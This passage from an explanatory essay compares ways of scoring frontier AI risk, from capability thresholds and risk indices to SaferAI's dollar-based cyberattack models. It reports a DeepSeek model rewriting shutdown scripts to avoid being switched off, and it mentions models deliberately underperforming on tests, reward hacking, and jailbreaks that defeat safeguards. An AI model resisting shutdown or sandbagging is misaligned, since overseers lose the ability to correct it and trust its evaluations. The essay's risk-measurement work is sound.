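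The same logic can produce a continuous score if we take the lowest result within each route and then the highest of those. Model A gets 0.9 and Model B gets 0.6. This score no longer reflects that a takeover is worse than a theft, so it makes sense only when the routes lead to similar amounts of harm.

AND rules are prone to missing dangerous models when each test is run only a few times. Suppose Model B's true success rate is 60% on every test. With ten runs per test, it has an 83% chance of reaching the 0.5 threshold on any one test but only a 58% chance of reaching it on all three, so the rule would miss it 42% of the time. A more cautious rule compares the threshold with the top of each Wilson interval instead of the observed score. Model B would then qualify for the takeover more than 99% of the time, and Model A would still fall short, since the top of its interval for raising privileges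 is 40%. But this rule also produces more false alarms. A model with a true rate of only 20% on every test would qualify about a quarter of the time. Running each test more times reduces both kinds of error.

### Thresholds in company policies

Companies mostly use rules rather than averages. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, compared twelve published company policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and found that nine contained capability thresholds as of December 2025. The Frontier Model Forum calls this structure "if-then". A company can write such conditions before the danger exists. The Forum also describes a second threshold for whether the model is acceptable once it has safeguards.

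Google DeepMind's policy resembles an AND/OR rule. The company identifies the main ways a model could cause severe harm and sets its "Critical Capability Levels" at the "minimal set of capabilities" a model would need to do so. OpenAI's "Critical" level for biology and chemistry contains an explicit OR. A model reaches it by enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat or, once somebody has connected it to the right equipment, by completing the whole process of making a biological threat without human help.

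Microsoft assigns a model one of four levels, from low to critical, based on the user's skill and the novelty of the weapon. A model is "high" if it gives meaningful help to an expert with a novel threat, or to a moderately skilled person with a known one. It is "critical" if it makes a known threat much easier for a low-skilled person.

These thresholds describe what a person could do with the model's help, and none of those quoted here is a test score. Someone still has to judge whether a given capability vector amounts to "meaningful" help, and two careful people could disagree. If a risk score has to come from a stated calculation, these levels only partly qualify. Microsoft defends qualitative thresholds as more flexible while understanding of the risks is still developing. METR notes that xAI and Magic, another developer, rely more heavily on quantitative benchmarks. This makes their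 decisions easier to check, but the value of a numerical threshold depends on the quality of the test. The EU's Code of Practice asks for "measurable" tiers, including at least one that the model hasn't reached.

Thresholds also need a baseline. OpenAI's "High" level for biology and chemistry measures a model's help against the tools available in 2021, which keeps the standard fixed. A developer can instead measure marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds beyond what people can already get. This is more natural for judging a single release, but the standard loosens as models improve. If ten releases in a row each added 5% to the risk, none might look significant, but together they would raise it by 63%.

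A threshold on a single capability can trigger action when an average score would not. X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026) reported that OpenAI paused parts of the development of its Astra model in August 2026 after the model crossed the "critical" threshold for cybersecurity. Under OpenAI's policy, a "High" model needs safeguards against misuse before release, but a "Critical" one needs them during development too. If OpenAI had averaged cybersecurity with biology and self-improvement, weaker results in those areas could have pulled the score below the threshold.

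### Coloured zones and risk matrices

The Shanghai AI Laboratory's SafeWork F1 reports sort models into green, yellow and red zones, using a "yellow line" as an early warning and a "red line" to mark intolerable risk. Models in the green zone are suitable for routine deployment with monitoring. Those in the yellow zone need stronger safeguards and controlled deployment, and those in the red zone require a halt to development or deployment. The first assessment, in 2025, covered seven areas and put all the recent frontier models in the green and yellow zones.

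Because each area has its own lines, a green result on persuasion can't cancel a red one on self-replication. But a colour doesn't show how close a model is to the next line, and it goes out of date. The February 2026 edition of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu et al., 2026) evaluated 13 models available by the end of January. On one set of hacking exercises, the models solved easy and medium tasks but consistently failed those that required long planning. That result went out of date later that year, when Claude Mythos succeeded on the UK AI Security Institute's simulations. A zone should therefore always come with a date and the name of the model.

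A risk matrix is a different kind of coloured chart, a grid with probability on one side, severity on the other, and a rating in each cell. The best-known critique, Louis Anthony Cox's *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), showed that a matrix can give a smaller risk the higher rating. Even a two-by-two grid can do this. Suppose the probability scale runs to 100% and splits at 50%, and the damage scale runs to $1 billion and splits at $500 million. The rating is low if both are in the lower half, high if both are in the upper half, and medium otherwise.

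| | Probability | Damage | Expected loss | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario 1 | 40% | $350 million | $140 million | Low |
| Scenario 2 | 70% | $50 million | $35 million | Medium |

Scenario 1 has four times the expected loss but gets the lower rating. The problem is most serious when severe events are rarer than mild ones. In both scenarios, the probability and the damage, as a share of $1 billion, add up to 0.75. If that were true of every scenario on the chart, every "low" would have a larger expected loss than every "medium", and a manager would do better to choose at random than to follow the ratings. Severe events are plausibly rarer than mild ones among AI risks too, with frequent small frauds and rare disasters.

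Cox also objected that matrices give very different risks the same rating. In the example, "low" covers every expected loss from nothing to almost $250 million. Ratings of severity also depend on the rater's attitude to risk, so two people can put the same hazard in different cells. Careful design helps a little. Cox showed, for instance, that a red cell shouldn't share an edge with a green one, because two almost identical hazards on either side of the edge would get opposite ratings. But an analyst who knows the probability and damage well enough to choose the right cell can usually multiply them instead. When the estimates are too vague to multiply, the grid is best read as a record of the rater's judgement.

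### Three published indices

The Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI runs a Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, which gives models a capability score and a safety score in four areas and combines the two scores into a Risk Index. In the first results, from late 2025, the highest index on record had risen over the previous year by 31% for cyberattacks, 38% for biology, 17% for chemistry and 50% for loss of control. The GPT and Claude families had consistently low indices, evidently because good safety results offset their capability. GPT-5, for example, had the top score on a test of understanding DNA and protein sequences.

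The simplest formula with this property, used here only as an illustration, is:

index = capability × (1 − safety)

A model with a capability score of 0.8 and a safety score of 0.95 gets an index of 0.04. If its safety score falls to 0.80 and its capability stays the same, the index rises to 0.16, four times as high. An index of this kind is very sensitive to small changes in the safety score of a well-protected model.

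Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China* reports that version 2.0 of the platform launched in July 2026, and that the indices rose "severalfold" as multiple models crossed a key threshold. An index can rise severalfold without expected harm rising by the same factor. A jump that coincides with a new version of an index is also hard to interpret unless the old models are rescored using the new version.

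The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, uses a plain average. As the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* explains, its Risk Index is the mean of six test results on a scale from 0 to 100, where lower is safer:

| Test | What it measures | Closest property |
|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test, refusal set | Usefulness on biology questions that could aid misuse | Capability and safeguard mixed |
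| Agent Red Teaming | Resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards | Safeguard |
| Humanity's Last Exam, miscalibration | Overconfidence on hard academic questions | Propensity |
| MASK | Giving false answers under pressure | Propensity |
| Machiavelli | Deception and exploitation in text-based scenarios | Propensity |
| TextQuests Harm | Harmful actions in text-based games | Propensity |

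The index mainly measures how models behave. Only the virology test depends directly on a dangerous capability, and refusals affect that result too. When the Center launched the index in late 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 had the best score, 33.6, and ranked second on the Center's capability indices. These results are consistent, but people who take "Risk Index" to mean dangerous capability will misread the index.

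The plain average also lets a low score on one danger fully offset a high score on an unrelated one. A model that scored 100 on the virology test and 10 on each of the others would average 25, which would have ranked it as the safest model on the list even though it would have been as helpful as possible to someone with dangerous questions about viruses.

In *CORTEX*, Muhammad, Yow and colleagues (2025) propose a more elaborate score for AI systems used in fields such as healthcare and finance. They drew 29 groups of weaknesses from more than 1,200 recorded incidents. For each weakness, they multiply likelihood by impact, then apply an exponential "risk-averse" function and weighted modifiers for context, governance, technical exposure, deployment and residual risk. A final layer simulates how much the score could vary, which few other indices attempt. The inputs are weaknesses such as poor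 traceability or performance that drifts over time, so CORTEX scores how a system might fail, not what a capable model could help an attacker do.

Including governance as a separate term in a weighted sum is risky because it lets paperwork offset danger. Suppose harm has a weight of 0.6 and poor governance a weight of 0.2, both on scales from 0 to 1. Moving from the worst governance to the best would then cancel a rise of 0.33 in the harm score. If better oversight prevents accidents, it should instead lower the likelihood or impact score, where evidence could confirm the effect.

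A risk-averse function has to be applied to the impact, before multiplying by likelihood, to give a rare disaster more weight than frequent small losses with the same expected total. If the function is applied to the product of likelihood and impact, both get the same score.

### Whether safeguards should offset capability

Suppose Model B's developer blocks 90% of harmful requests and Model A's developer blocks 50%. Reducing each model's geometric mean by that percentage gives 0.06 for Model B and 0.22 for Model A, so Model A now ranks as riskier. But if both developers publish their models' weights, the learned numbers that make a model work, anyone can run the models without the developers' filters and retrain them to stop refusing. The scores then return to 0.60 for Model B and 0.43 for Model A, and Model B ranks as riskier again.

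Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), which the Chinese developer DeepSeek commissioned, tested an open-weight model with and without additional guardrails. The model's dangerous capabilities were weaker than those of the best open and closed models in all five areas tested, but jailbreak attacks that adapted to its defences cut its safety scores by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. Guardrails improved its resistance by 18.2 to 47.3 points, but people who download the weights can leave the guardrails out. Concordia AI concluded that lower dangerous capability doesn't necessarily mean lower risk in deployment.

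For a model with a capability of 0.6, a 50-point drop in the safety score, from 0.9 to 0.4, raises the discounted score from 0.06 to 0.36. Any discount should therefore use results obtained under attack, though even those can make a model look safer than it is. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by an AI security company, gives GPT-6.2 Astra a 2.9% chance of yielding to one attempt to get help with biological weapons. Treating that as a 97% reduction in risk may be fair for someone who tries once, but if attempts were independent, someone who made 50 would have a 77% chance of at least one success. Real attempts aren't independent, since some requests are much harder to get through than others, but repeated attempts still raise the chance of success.

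For misuse of open-weight models, I think safeguards should get almost no credit. An unskilled user may not know how to remove them, but one skilled person can publish a copy without them for everyone else. For loss of control, an operator who keeps the guardrails on can reasonably claim some credit, because the people running the system usually want them to work. In Concordia AI's tests, the DeepSeek model rewrote shutdown scripts to avoid being switched off in 40% of relevant cases without guardrails and in 12% with them. The model often appeared to recognise that it was being tested, so the exact percentages deserve caution.

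A publisher can avoid much of the argument over whether to count safeguards by giving two scores, one for capability alone and one that accounts for the safeguards a determined attacker would face. For open-weight models, the two misuse scores should be nearly the same.

### Publishing a profile instead

A publisher can also leave the results uncombined. Gray Swan takes this approach, with reports on 78 models that list the results test by test. Three of the models from November 2026 have these results, where lower is better:

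| | Chemical misuse safeguards | Biological misuse safeguards | Reward hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% | 8.0% |

The first two columns show how often an attempt to get past the safeguards succeeds, and the last shows how often the model cheats on ordinary tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra does best in every column and Gemini 4 Neon does worst, so any sensible formula would rank the three models in the same order, whatever its weights. Neither Model A nor Model B does better on every measurement. A profile makes that obvious, but reducing them to scores of 0.633 and 0.600 hides it and makes their ranking look settled.

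Separate results also show changes that an average would hide. In May 2026, Concordia AI reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. A combined score might have shown a modest improvement, which would do little to help someone decide which problem to work on.

The main argument against profiles is that decisions require combining the results anyway. A company must decide whether to release a model, and without a formula for weighing biology against hacking, the people deciding will weigh them informally, and nobody can check the weights. Profiles also make it easy for a developer to advertise its best result. The tracker has 16 results for GPT-6.2 Astra and eight for Gemini 4 Neon, so a reader who averages each model's results will be comparing different sets of tests.

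For release decisions, a profile with a threshold in each area seems better than an average, because it keeps the dangers separate and still gives a definite answer. For public rankings, a single number is less harmful if its publisher shows how much it depends on the weights, as Emmerson and colleagues do with their slider. For example, Model A has a higher arithmetic mean than Model B whenever the weight on raising privileges is below 0.375, which is true for 61% of the possible ways to divide the weights among the three tests. This doesn't mean there is a 61% probability that Model A is riskier, since many of those weightings would make no sense for a given attack.

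## Computing expected harm from a model of an attack

An analyst can use a description of the attack to decide how much raising privileges should count when comparing Models A and B, which test results alone can't determine. The description covers what attackers have to do, how often they would succeed without AI, and how much each success costs the victim. With numbers for all of these, the analyst can estimate risk in dollars instead of as an index.

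In December 2025 SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, published the method of Murray and colleagues together with a large application of it. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built scenario models of nine kinds of cyberattack. For each one they calculate:

expected yearly harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ) × damage per success

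Here p₁ to pₙ are the chances of succeeding at each step of the attack. Businesses already do similar calculations. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) describes FAIR, a method that breaks a company's cyber risk into factors and estimates the yearly financial loss. SaferAI extends this approach by making the factors depend on what an AI system can do in tests.

### Six steps from scenario to estimate

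The method goes as follows:

1. Choose the scenarios. Lists of attackers, targets and attack methods gave 560 possible combinations for cybercrime. The team kept a few that were common, realistic and likely to change with AI.
2. Break each scenario into the factors in the formula.
3. Estimate the baseline value of each factor.
4. Choose tests that bear on those factors. From two dozen cybersecurity benchmarks, the team kept Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, which uses real software flaws from programs that pay people to report them.
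5. Ask specialists what value each factor would take if attackers had an AI system that could solve tasks up to a given difficulty.
6. Combine the estimates, with their uncertainty, into a range for the total harm.

The attack steps come from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts what attackers do into 14 aims, such as gaining access or moving through a network. A scenario includes an aim only if failing at it would stop the attack. Narrow steps are easier to estimate and closer to what a test measures. But Murray and colleagues point out that dividing a step further leaves out some ways of succeeding that a specialist would have considered when judging the whole step.

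The nine scenarios rate attackers' capability on a scale from the research organisation RAND. The scale runs from OC1, an amateur with a few days and up to $1,000, to OC5, a top-priority operation by one of the most capable states. An OC3 operation is comparable to one by ten experienced professionals with up to $1 million.

| Attacker | Attack | Target | Estimated risk with late-2025 AI |
|---|---|---|---|
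| OC1 | Phishing, then altering an invoice | Small and medium-sized firms | Rises, the most of any scenario |
| OC2 | Stealing data with bought passwords | Clinics, law firms, schools | Rises |
| OC2 | Stealing passwords to sell | Small and medium-sized firms | Rises |
| OC3 | Flooding a service with traffic | Banks, shops, telecoms | Rises |
| OC3 | Ransomware | Small and medium-sized firms | Rises |
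| OC3 | Ransomware | Large firms | Falls |
| OC4 | Sabotage | Mid-sized power utilities | Rises |
| OC4 | Sabotage | Large power utilities | Rises |
| OC5 | Espionage | Weapons and aerospace contractors | Falls |

The baseline for ransomware attacks on smaller firms shows how rough the starting numbers are. The team began with about 700 gangs that use ransomware supplied by larger groups. They assumed that 200 of these had around ten members, that 40% of those 200 targeted smaller firms, that 40% of those both stole and encrypted data, and that 29% of those got in through software flaws. That leaves about ten gangs, with a plausible range of 1 to 40. Each gang makes perhaps 200 attempts a year, with a range of 75 to 500. Multiplying the most likely values gives 2,000 attempts a year, but the total is 75 if both values are at the low end of their ranges and 20,000 if both are at the high end.

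For the same scenario, the baseline chances of success are 60% for gaining access, 50% for running malicious code, 70% for raising privileges, 65% for moving through the network and 80% for the final encryption. Multiplying these gives an 11% chance that all five steps succeed. About 30% of victims then pay.

A specialist reviewed each baseline. To test this review, Murray and colleagues secretly falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to one reviewer, and he objected to all three. This suggests that reviewers can catch badly wrong values. Smaller errors may survive, since people who are given an estimate tend to stay close to it.

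### The two models in dollars

Suppose 100 attackers each try to break into ten networks a year, and each success costs the victim $50,000. An attacker has to gain access, move through the network and raise privileges. Without AI, the three steps succeed with probability 0.2, 0.5 and 0.2. A perfect test score would raise these to 0.6, 0.7 and 0.6, and the probability rises in a straight line in between:

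probability = value without AI + test score × (value at a perfect score − value without AI)

Model A scored 0.9 on gaining access, so its users succeed at that step with probability 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.56. The full results are:

| | Gaining access | Moving through | Raising privileges | All three steps | Expected yearly harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 2.0% | $1.00 million |
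| Model A | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.24 | 9.1% | $4.57 million |
| Model B | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.44 | 12.0% | $6.00 million |

Model B is almost a third riskier than Model A, although Model A's test scores have the higher arithmetic mean. Multiplying the steps resembles taking a geometric mean of the scores. But if Model A had scored zero on raising privileges, its geometric mean would be zero, while its expected harm would still be $3.8 million, because attackers could rely on their own skill at that step.

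The ranking reverses if each of the 100 attackers is a gang with its own specialist, who raises privileges 60% of the time with or without AI. Expected harm is then $3.0 million without AI, $11.4 million with Model A and $8.2 million with Model B. If the original attackers used the better of the two models at each step, expected harm would be $8.4 million.

None of these figures is more precise than the tests behind it. Model A's expected harm ranges from $4.0 million to $6.9 million across the Wilson interval for its success rate at raising privileges (2% to 40%), so a few more test runs could raise its estimate above Model B's.

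### The Bayesian network

SaferAI draws each scenario as a Bayesian network, a diagram of boxes and arrows. Each box holds an uncertain quantity, such as the number of attackers or whether they gain access. An arrow from one box to another means the probabilities in the second depend on the value of the first. Test results are at the top, with arrows leading down to the factors they affect. To score an AI system, the analyst sets the test boxes to the system's results, and a computer calculates the probabilities in the boxes below. If a result is uncertain, the analyst can enter several possible values with a probability for each.

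The network also records how the steps fit together. When an attacker needs every step, the probabilities multiply. When either of two methods will do and the attacker can try both, the chance of success is 1 − (1 − p)(1 − q), where p and q are the chances that each method works and the two are independent. For example, phishing that works 20% of the time and a software flaw that works 30% of the time together give 44%. But if trying one method rules out the other, the chance is at most 30%. SaferAI calls this case a "CHOICE", to distinguish it from the ordinary "OR".

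Step probabilities can be multiplied even if the steps aren't independent, as long as each number is the chance of success *given that the earlier steps succeeded*. Suppose half of the networks in the example are badly defended and half are well defended. Without AI, the three steps succeed with probability 0.35, 0.8 and 0.35 on the weak networks and 0.05, 0.2 and 0.05 on the strong ones. The averages are still 0.2, 0.5 and 0.2, and their product is still 2%. The true rate is 4.9%, because the attackers who get past the first step are mostly in weak networks, where the later steps are easy as well. Expected harm without AI would be about $2.5 million instead of $1 million.

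Murray and colleagues therefore ask for conditional probabilities, such as the chance that an attacker who has completed the previous step will then gain higher privileges. This works as long as the specialists estimate that probability rather than an average over all targets. Crime statistics can introduce a similar error, because the success rates for successive steps usually come from different groups of attacks.

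### Fitting distributions and sampling from them

Specialists give a range as well as a best guess, so each factor needs a curve that shows how probable the different values are. For probabilities, the team uses beta distributions, which are flexible curves that stay between 0 and 1. For quantities such as attackers or dollars, it uses a relative called the PERT distribution, which has a lowest value, a most likely value and a highest value. Its average is:

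average = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

The computer adjusts the two ends until the curve puts the right share of its area inside the specialist's range. In the example, suppose the fitted curves are:

| | Lowest | Most likely | Highest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 20 | 70 | 300 | 100 |
| Attempts per attacker per year | 2 | 8 | 26 | 10 |
| Damage per success | $10,000 | $30,000 | $170,000 | $50,000 |

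The numbers used above are averages. Multiplying the most likely values instead would give $2.0 million of expected harm for Model B, a third of the correct figure. This is an easy mistake to make because people asked for a best guess tend to give the most likely value.

Monte Carlo sampling calculates the total many times with randomly drawn inputs. Each time, the computer picks one value from each curve, for instance 60 attackers, 15 attempts each and $80,000 per success. With Model B's 12% success rate, the total for that draw is $8.6 million. After thousands of draws, the totals form a distribution. For Model B, with the step probabilities held fixed and the other factors independent, the totals average $6.0 million. Half are below about $4.2 million, and roughly 16% are above $10 million. Roughly 9% are above $10 million for Model A, and almost none are without AI.

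When several specialists give estimates, Murray and colleagues take all the values in each draw from the same person. Suppose one specialist expects 50 attackers making 5 attempts each, and another expects 150 making 15 each. Their totals are 250 and 2,250 attempts, which average 1,250. If draws could also combine one specialist's number of attackers with the other's number of attempts per attacker, the average would fall to 1,000, and some draws would use combinations that neither specialist believes in.

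The spread of the totals describes uncertainty about the *average* yearly harm and leaves out random variation from year to year. This omission hardly matters with 120 successful attacks a year, but the actual harm from a once-in-a-century disaster is zero in almost every year. Covering both kinds of uncertainty requires a second round of sampling that simulates individual years, which SaferAI's models don't yet include.

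### What the nine models found

With AI at the level of late 2025, estimated total risk was above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios. The estimates were again significantly higher for AI that could solve all the tasks in both benchmarks. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions at this stage and offer them as a starting point for criticism, so the direction of the changes deserves more attention than their size.

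The chance that an attack succeeds rose with late-2025 AI in every scenario except espionage and data theft with bought passwords. The number of attacks also rose in most scenarios, and no single one of the four factors drove the increase in expected harm in every scenario. The team paired scenarios with small and large targets to see whether AI would let attackers move up to bigger victims. There was no clear sign of this for ransomware, where the estimated number of gangs attacking smaller firms grew with AI while the number attacking large firms barely changed. Results were mixed for power utilities, with more attackers going after large utilities but smaller gains in successful attacks there.

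The fall in risk in two scenarios may be partly an artifact of how the estimates were made. Nine human specialists supplied the AI-related estimates for ransomware against smaller firms, but for the other eight scenarios the team used a language model prompted to answer as five different specialists. These simulated specialists expected current AI tools to hinder highly skilled attackers, which is plausible. But they also gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline, and that alone lowers the average. In the example, damage without AI ranges from $10,000 to $170,000, with a most likely value of $30,000 and an average of $50,000. If a simulated specialist raised the most likely value to $35,000 but gave a range of $20,000 to $60,000, the average would fall to about $37,000. AI would then appear to reduce harm, even though the specialist expected it to increase the typical loss.

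The simulated specialists' estimates may also have made the other results too low. In the one scenario that both groups estimated, the humans expected a much larger increase in total risk, sometimes more than ten times as large.

Estimates rose more steeply with harder BountyBench tasks than with harder Cybench tasks. One possible reason is that BountyBench uses real software flaws, which may be better evidence about real attacks than Cybench's puzzles. Or the chosen BountyBench tasks may cover a wider range of difficulty, making each step up larger. The study can't separate the two explanations. Neither benchmark tests the ability to deceive people, but the largest increase was in the phishing scenario, so that result depends heavily on guesses about how well an AI system that is good at hacking could also deceive people by email.

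Uncertainty grew with capability in nearly every scenario. The human specialists' estimates also became more lopsided, with a long tail of very high values. Their average total risk was higher than at least three quarters of the draws, so a minority of extreme draws largely determined it. Anyone reporting the average of such a distribution should also give the median.

The "late-2025" level is already out of date. It corresponds to Claude Sonnet 4.5, which solved 55% of the Cybench tasks it attempted, and to an older OpenAI system that solved 12.5% of BountyBench. Murray and colleagues had no BountyBench results for newer models, so they probably underestimated what AI could do even then. The UK AI Security Institute then estimated that cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months. According to The Decoder, it shortened this to 4.7 months in February 2026, and Claude Mythos Preview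 and GPT-5.5 later exceeded even the faster trend. The Bank for International Settlements reports that these two models solved 68.6% and 71.4% of the institute's expert-level hacking tasks. Results on those tasks can't be placed on SaferAI's scale because the tests are different, but SaferAI's estimates for fully solved benchmarks are probably a better guide to late 2026 than its "late-2025" estimates.

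### Dependence, defences and missing attacks

Conditional probabilities account for dependence between the steps, but not between the steps and the other factors. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that more people may attempt an attack when it succeeds more often, and that their models don't calculate this effect. Model B raises the success rate sixfold. If that attracted 50% more attackers, expected harm would be $9.0 million instead of $6.0 million. The specialists can allow for this when they estimate the number of attackers, but only if they have a good idea of how the other factors will change.

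If testers fail to draw out a model's full ability, or the model deliberately underperforms, every factor that depends on the tests will be too low in every scenario, so building more scenarios won't average out the error. Murray and colleagues expect that if a network included the chance of such an error, it would matter more than any other parameter.

The models keep defences fixed as AI improves, on the grounds that attackers are likely to adopt it faster than defenders. This probably makes the long-run estimates too high, because companies that lose more money to attacks will spend more on security, and they can use AI to find flaws in their own systems. To cancel out the increase in Model B, defenders would have to cut the success rate at each of the three steps by about 45%. That would be hard for a small firm to do in one year, though perhaps feasible for a large bank over several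 years.

SaferAI also assumes that attackers can use all of the AI system's abilities, since people regularly get around safeguards. Murray and colleagues suggest adding a factor for the chance that an attacker gets this full access. The factor should reduce only the uplift. If safeguards stopped half of the attackers from getting any useful help from Model B, those attackers would still cause harm at the baseline rate, so the total would be $1.0 million + 0.5 × $5.0 million = $3.5 million. Halving the whole $6.0 million would be wrong because the safeguards don't prevent crimes that don't involve AI.

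Adding up the risks from the nine scenarios doesn't give the total risk from cyberattacks. Some scenarios overlap, since passwords stolen in one can be used for ransomware in another. Other attacks are missing, because the team favoured attacks that have been common in the past and had to define each one narrowly enough for specialists to estimate. Within a scenario, the networks also omit any way an attack could succeed that nobody thought of.

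An estimate of expected harm built only from familiar crimes such as ransomware would miss computer worms, which could outweigh many of the attacks it includes. Worms are malicious programs that spread by themselves from machine to machine. GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* reports a pilot survey that asked cybersecurity experts and skilled forecasters what would happen if AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled attackers to develop elite attack tools. In that scenario, their median estimate of the chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 roughly tripled, and expected damage from worms rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars a year.

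Worms also show why extreme losses are hard to estimate. If one attack in a thousand causes ten thousand times the usual damage, it accounts for about 90% of the expected harm, but a specialist thinking of a typical case will leave it out. Murray and colleagues recommend modelling such extremes separately.

### Coarse bands instead of dollars

With this much uncertainty, giving only an order of magnitude may seem more honest. According to Murray and colleagues, Wisakanto and colleagues (2025) sort likelihood and severity into broad bands and combine them in a matrix with ten levels of risk. They estimate likelihood by multiplying the chance that a capability exists, the chance that someone misuses it if it does, and the chance that the misuse leads to harm.

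Using bands takes much less work than estimating every step of an attack, and it can cover dangers for which nobody has crime statistics. But it hides most of the differences in the example. With a band from $1 million to $10 million, Model A, Model B and the baseline would all get the same rating, though Model B causes six times as much harm as there would be without AI. Bands don't remove the uncertainty from a calculation either. If each of the three chances is between 1% and 10%, their product is anywhere between one in a million and one in a thousand.

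Bands work well for a first pass over many scenarios. If a scenario's estimate is a thousand times below the acceptable limit, a more detailed model is unlikely to change the decision. The detailed model is worth building when the estimate is close to the limit or someone has to choose between two safeguards that each reduce the risk by half or less.

### Comparing the estimate with a tolerance limit

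A tolerance limit sets how much harm is acceptable for a given amount of use. Aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours specifies the event, the rate and the unit of exposure. A fleet that flies 50 million hours a year, with every aircraft exactly at the limit, would have such a failure about once in 20 years. AI has no agreed unit of exposure like the flight hour. If a regulator allowed each AI developer a 1% yearly chance of a billion-dollar disaster, and 20 developers each ran that full risk, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 18% a year. A limit for AI therefore has to specify whether it applies to one model, one company or all companies together.

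Murray and colleagues propose dividing a general limit on harm into limits for each scenario, then working out how strong the safeguards must be to meet them. Suppose a regulator accepts up to $50 million a year of harm from all network intrusions, and the invented attack accounts for a tenth of that. The limit for this scenario is then $5 million. Model A's expected harm of $4.57 million is within the limit, but Model B's $6.0 million exceeds it. To reduce that to $5.0 million, Model B's developer would have to show that its safeguards keep at least one attacker in five from getting any useful help. The weak point is the assumed share of a tenth, because the harm in SaferAI's scenarios grows at different rates as AI improves, and a share based on past crime may soon be wrong.

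A limit can also allow for uncertainty. For example, a regulator might require at least 90% confidence that the average yearly harm is below $10 million. Both models have an average below $10 million, but Model A would just pass, with roughly 9% of its draws above the limit, and Model B would fail, with 16%. This rule gives developers a reason to run more tests, because a narrower range makes it easier to pass. It also gives them a reason to report ranges that are too narrow, so someone other than the developer should check them.

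Most companies set limits on capability instead of harm. *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management*, an earlier SaferAI essay, argues that they are still choosing a risk tolerance, even if they don't realise it. Two people who disagree about a capability threshold may disagree about how likely a disaster is, or they may agree that the chance is 5% and disagree about whether that is acceptable. The essay recommends choosing the tolerance first and working backwards to a capability threshold and matching safeguards. In the example, a model with equal scores on all three tests reaches the $5 million limit at a score of about 0.52. That score can't serve as a threshold for the average, though, because Model A averages 0.63 and is still below the limit.

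## Estimating how a test score changes the chance of harm

The dollar figures for Models A and B depended on an invented rule that an attacker's chance of completing each step rises in a straight line with the model's test score. A real estimate needs a better-founded mapping curve, which is a function from a test result to a quantity such as the chance that a step succeeds. Ideally the curve would come from records of attacks, but too few recorded attacks involve AI, so Murray and colleagues ask specialists.

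### Drawing the curve

The analyst asks specialists how likely an attacker with full access to an AI system would be to complete a given step if a particular task were the hardest one the system could solve. "Hardest" means that the system solves this task and easier ones more than 90% of the time, and mostly fails at harder ones. The analyst repeats the question for roughly five tasks of increasing difficulty from one benchmark. Specialists should consider everything else such a system could probably do, as well as the skill that the task tests. Each answer gives one point on a graph, and the analyst interpolates between the points.

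Suppose specialists gave these answers for raising privileges, the third step in the invented attack:

| Test score | No AI | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 20% | 22% | 28% | 45% | 60% |

Both ends match the earlier straight line, but most of the increase now comes in the upper half. Model B scored 0.6, so its users succeed with probability 0.28 + (0.10/0.25) × (0.45 − 0.28) = 0.348, down from 0.44. If the other two steps keep their straight lines, Model B's expected harm falls from $6.0 million a year to $4.75 million, and Model A's from $4.57 million to $3.96 million. Model B is still the riskier of the two, but it now meets the $5 million limit it failed before. Its test results haven't changed, so a few specialists' opinions about the middle of the range decided whether its developer needs stronger safeguards.

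SaferAI draws similar curves for the number of attackers, the number of attempts each one makes and the damage per success. To estimate the number of attackers, specialists have to judge whether AI would draw in people who lack the skill to attempt the crime today. To save effort, the team leaves out any step that attackers already complete at least 85% of the time, since AI can't raise that rate much.

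The method also requires tasks ranked by difficulty. Cybench, the set of hacking puzzles, records how long the fastest human team took on each one. BountyBench has no equally reliable measure, so Murray and colleagues had a language model rank its tasks in four ways: by scoring each task, by estimating how long a person would need, by repeatedly picking the easiest remaining task, and by repeatedly picking the hardest. They merged the four lists with a Borda count, which gives each task points for its place in every list. As a check, they had a cybersecurity expert rank some of the tasks.

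SaferAI's calculation treated Claude Sonnet 4.5 as a system whose hardest solvable task was Labyrinth Linguist, a Cybench puzzle. Representing a system by a single task loses information when the system solves some hard tasks and fails some easy ones, as most real systems do.

### Turning an answer into a distribution

Expert elicitation is a structured way to get numerical estimates, with their uncertainty, from specialists. The best-known version is the Delphi method, which RAND developed in the 1950s. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) describes it as a process in which experts answer separately, read an anonymous summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and then revise their own answers.

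SaferAI uses a variant called IDEA, which stands for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". The experts study the evidence and each make a first estimate alone. They then discuss the estimates as a group, which lets them share evidence and find out whether they have read the question the same way. Each expert then makes a second estimate, without having to agree with the others, and the analyst combines the second estimates mathematically.

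For each quantity, an expert gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and a percentage confidence that the true value lies between the two bounds. Letting experts choose that percentage is supposed to reduce overconfidence.

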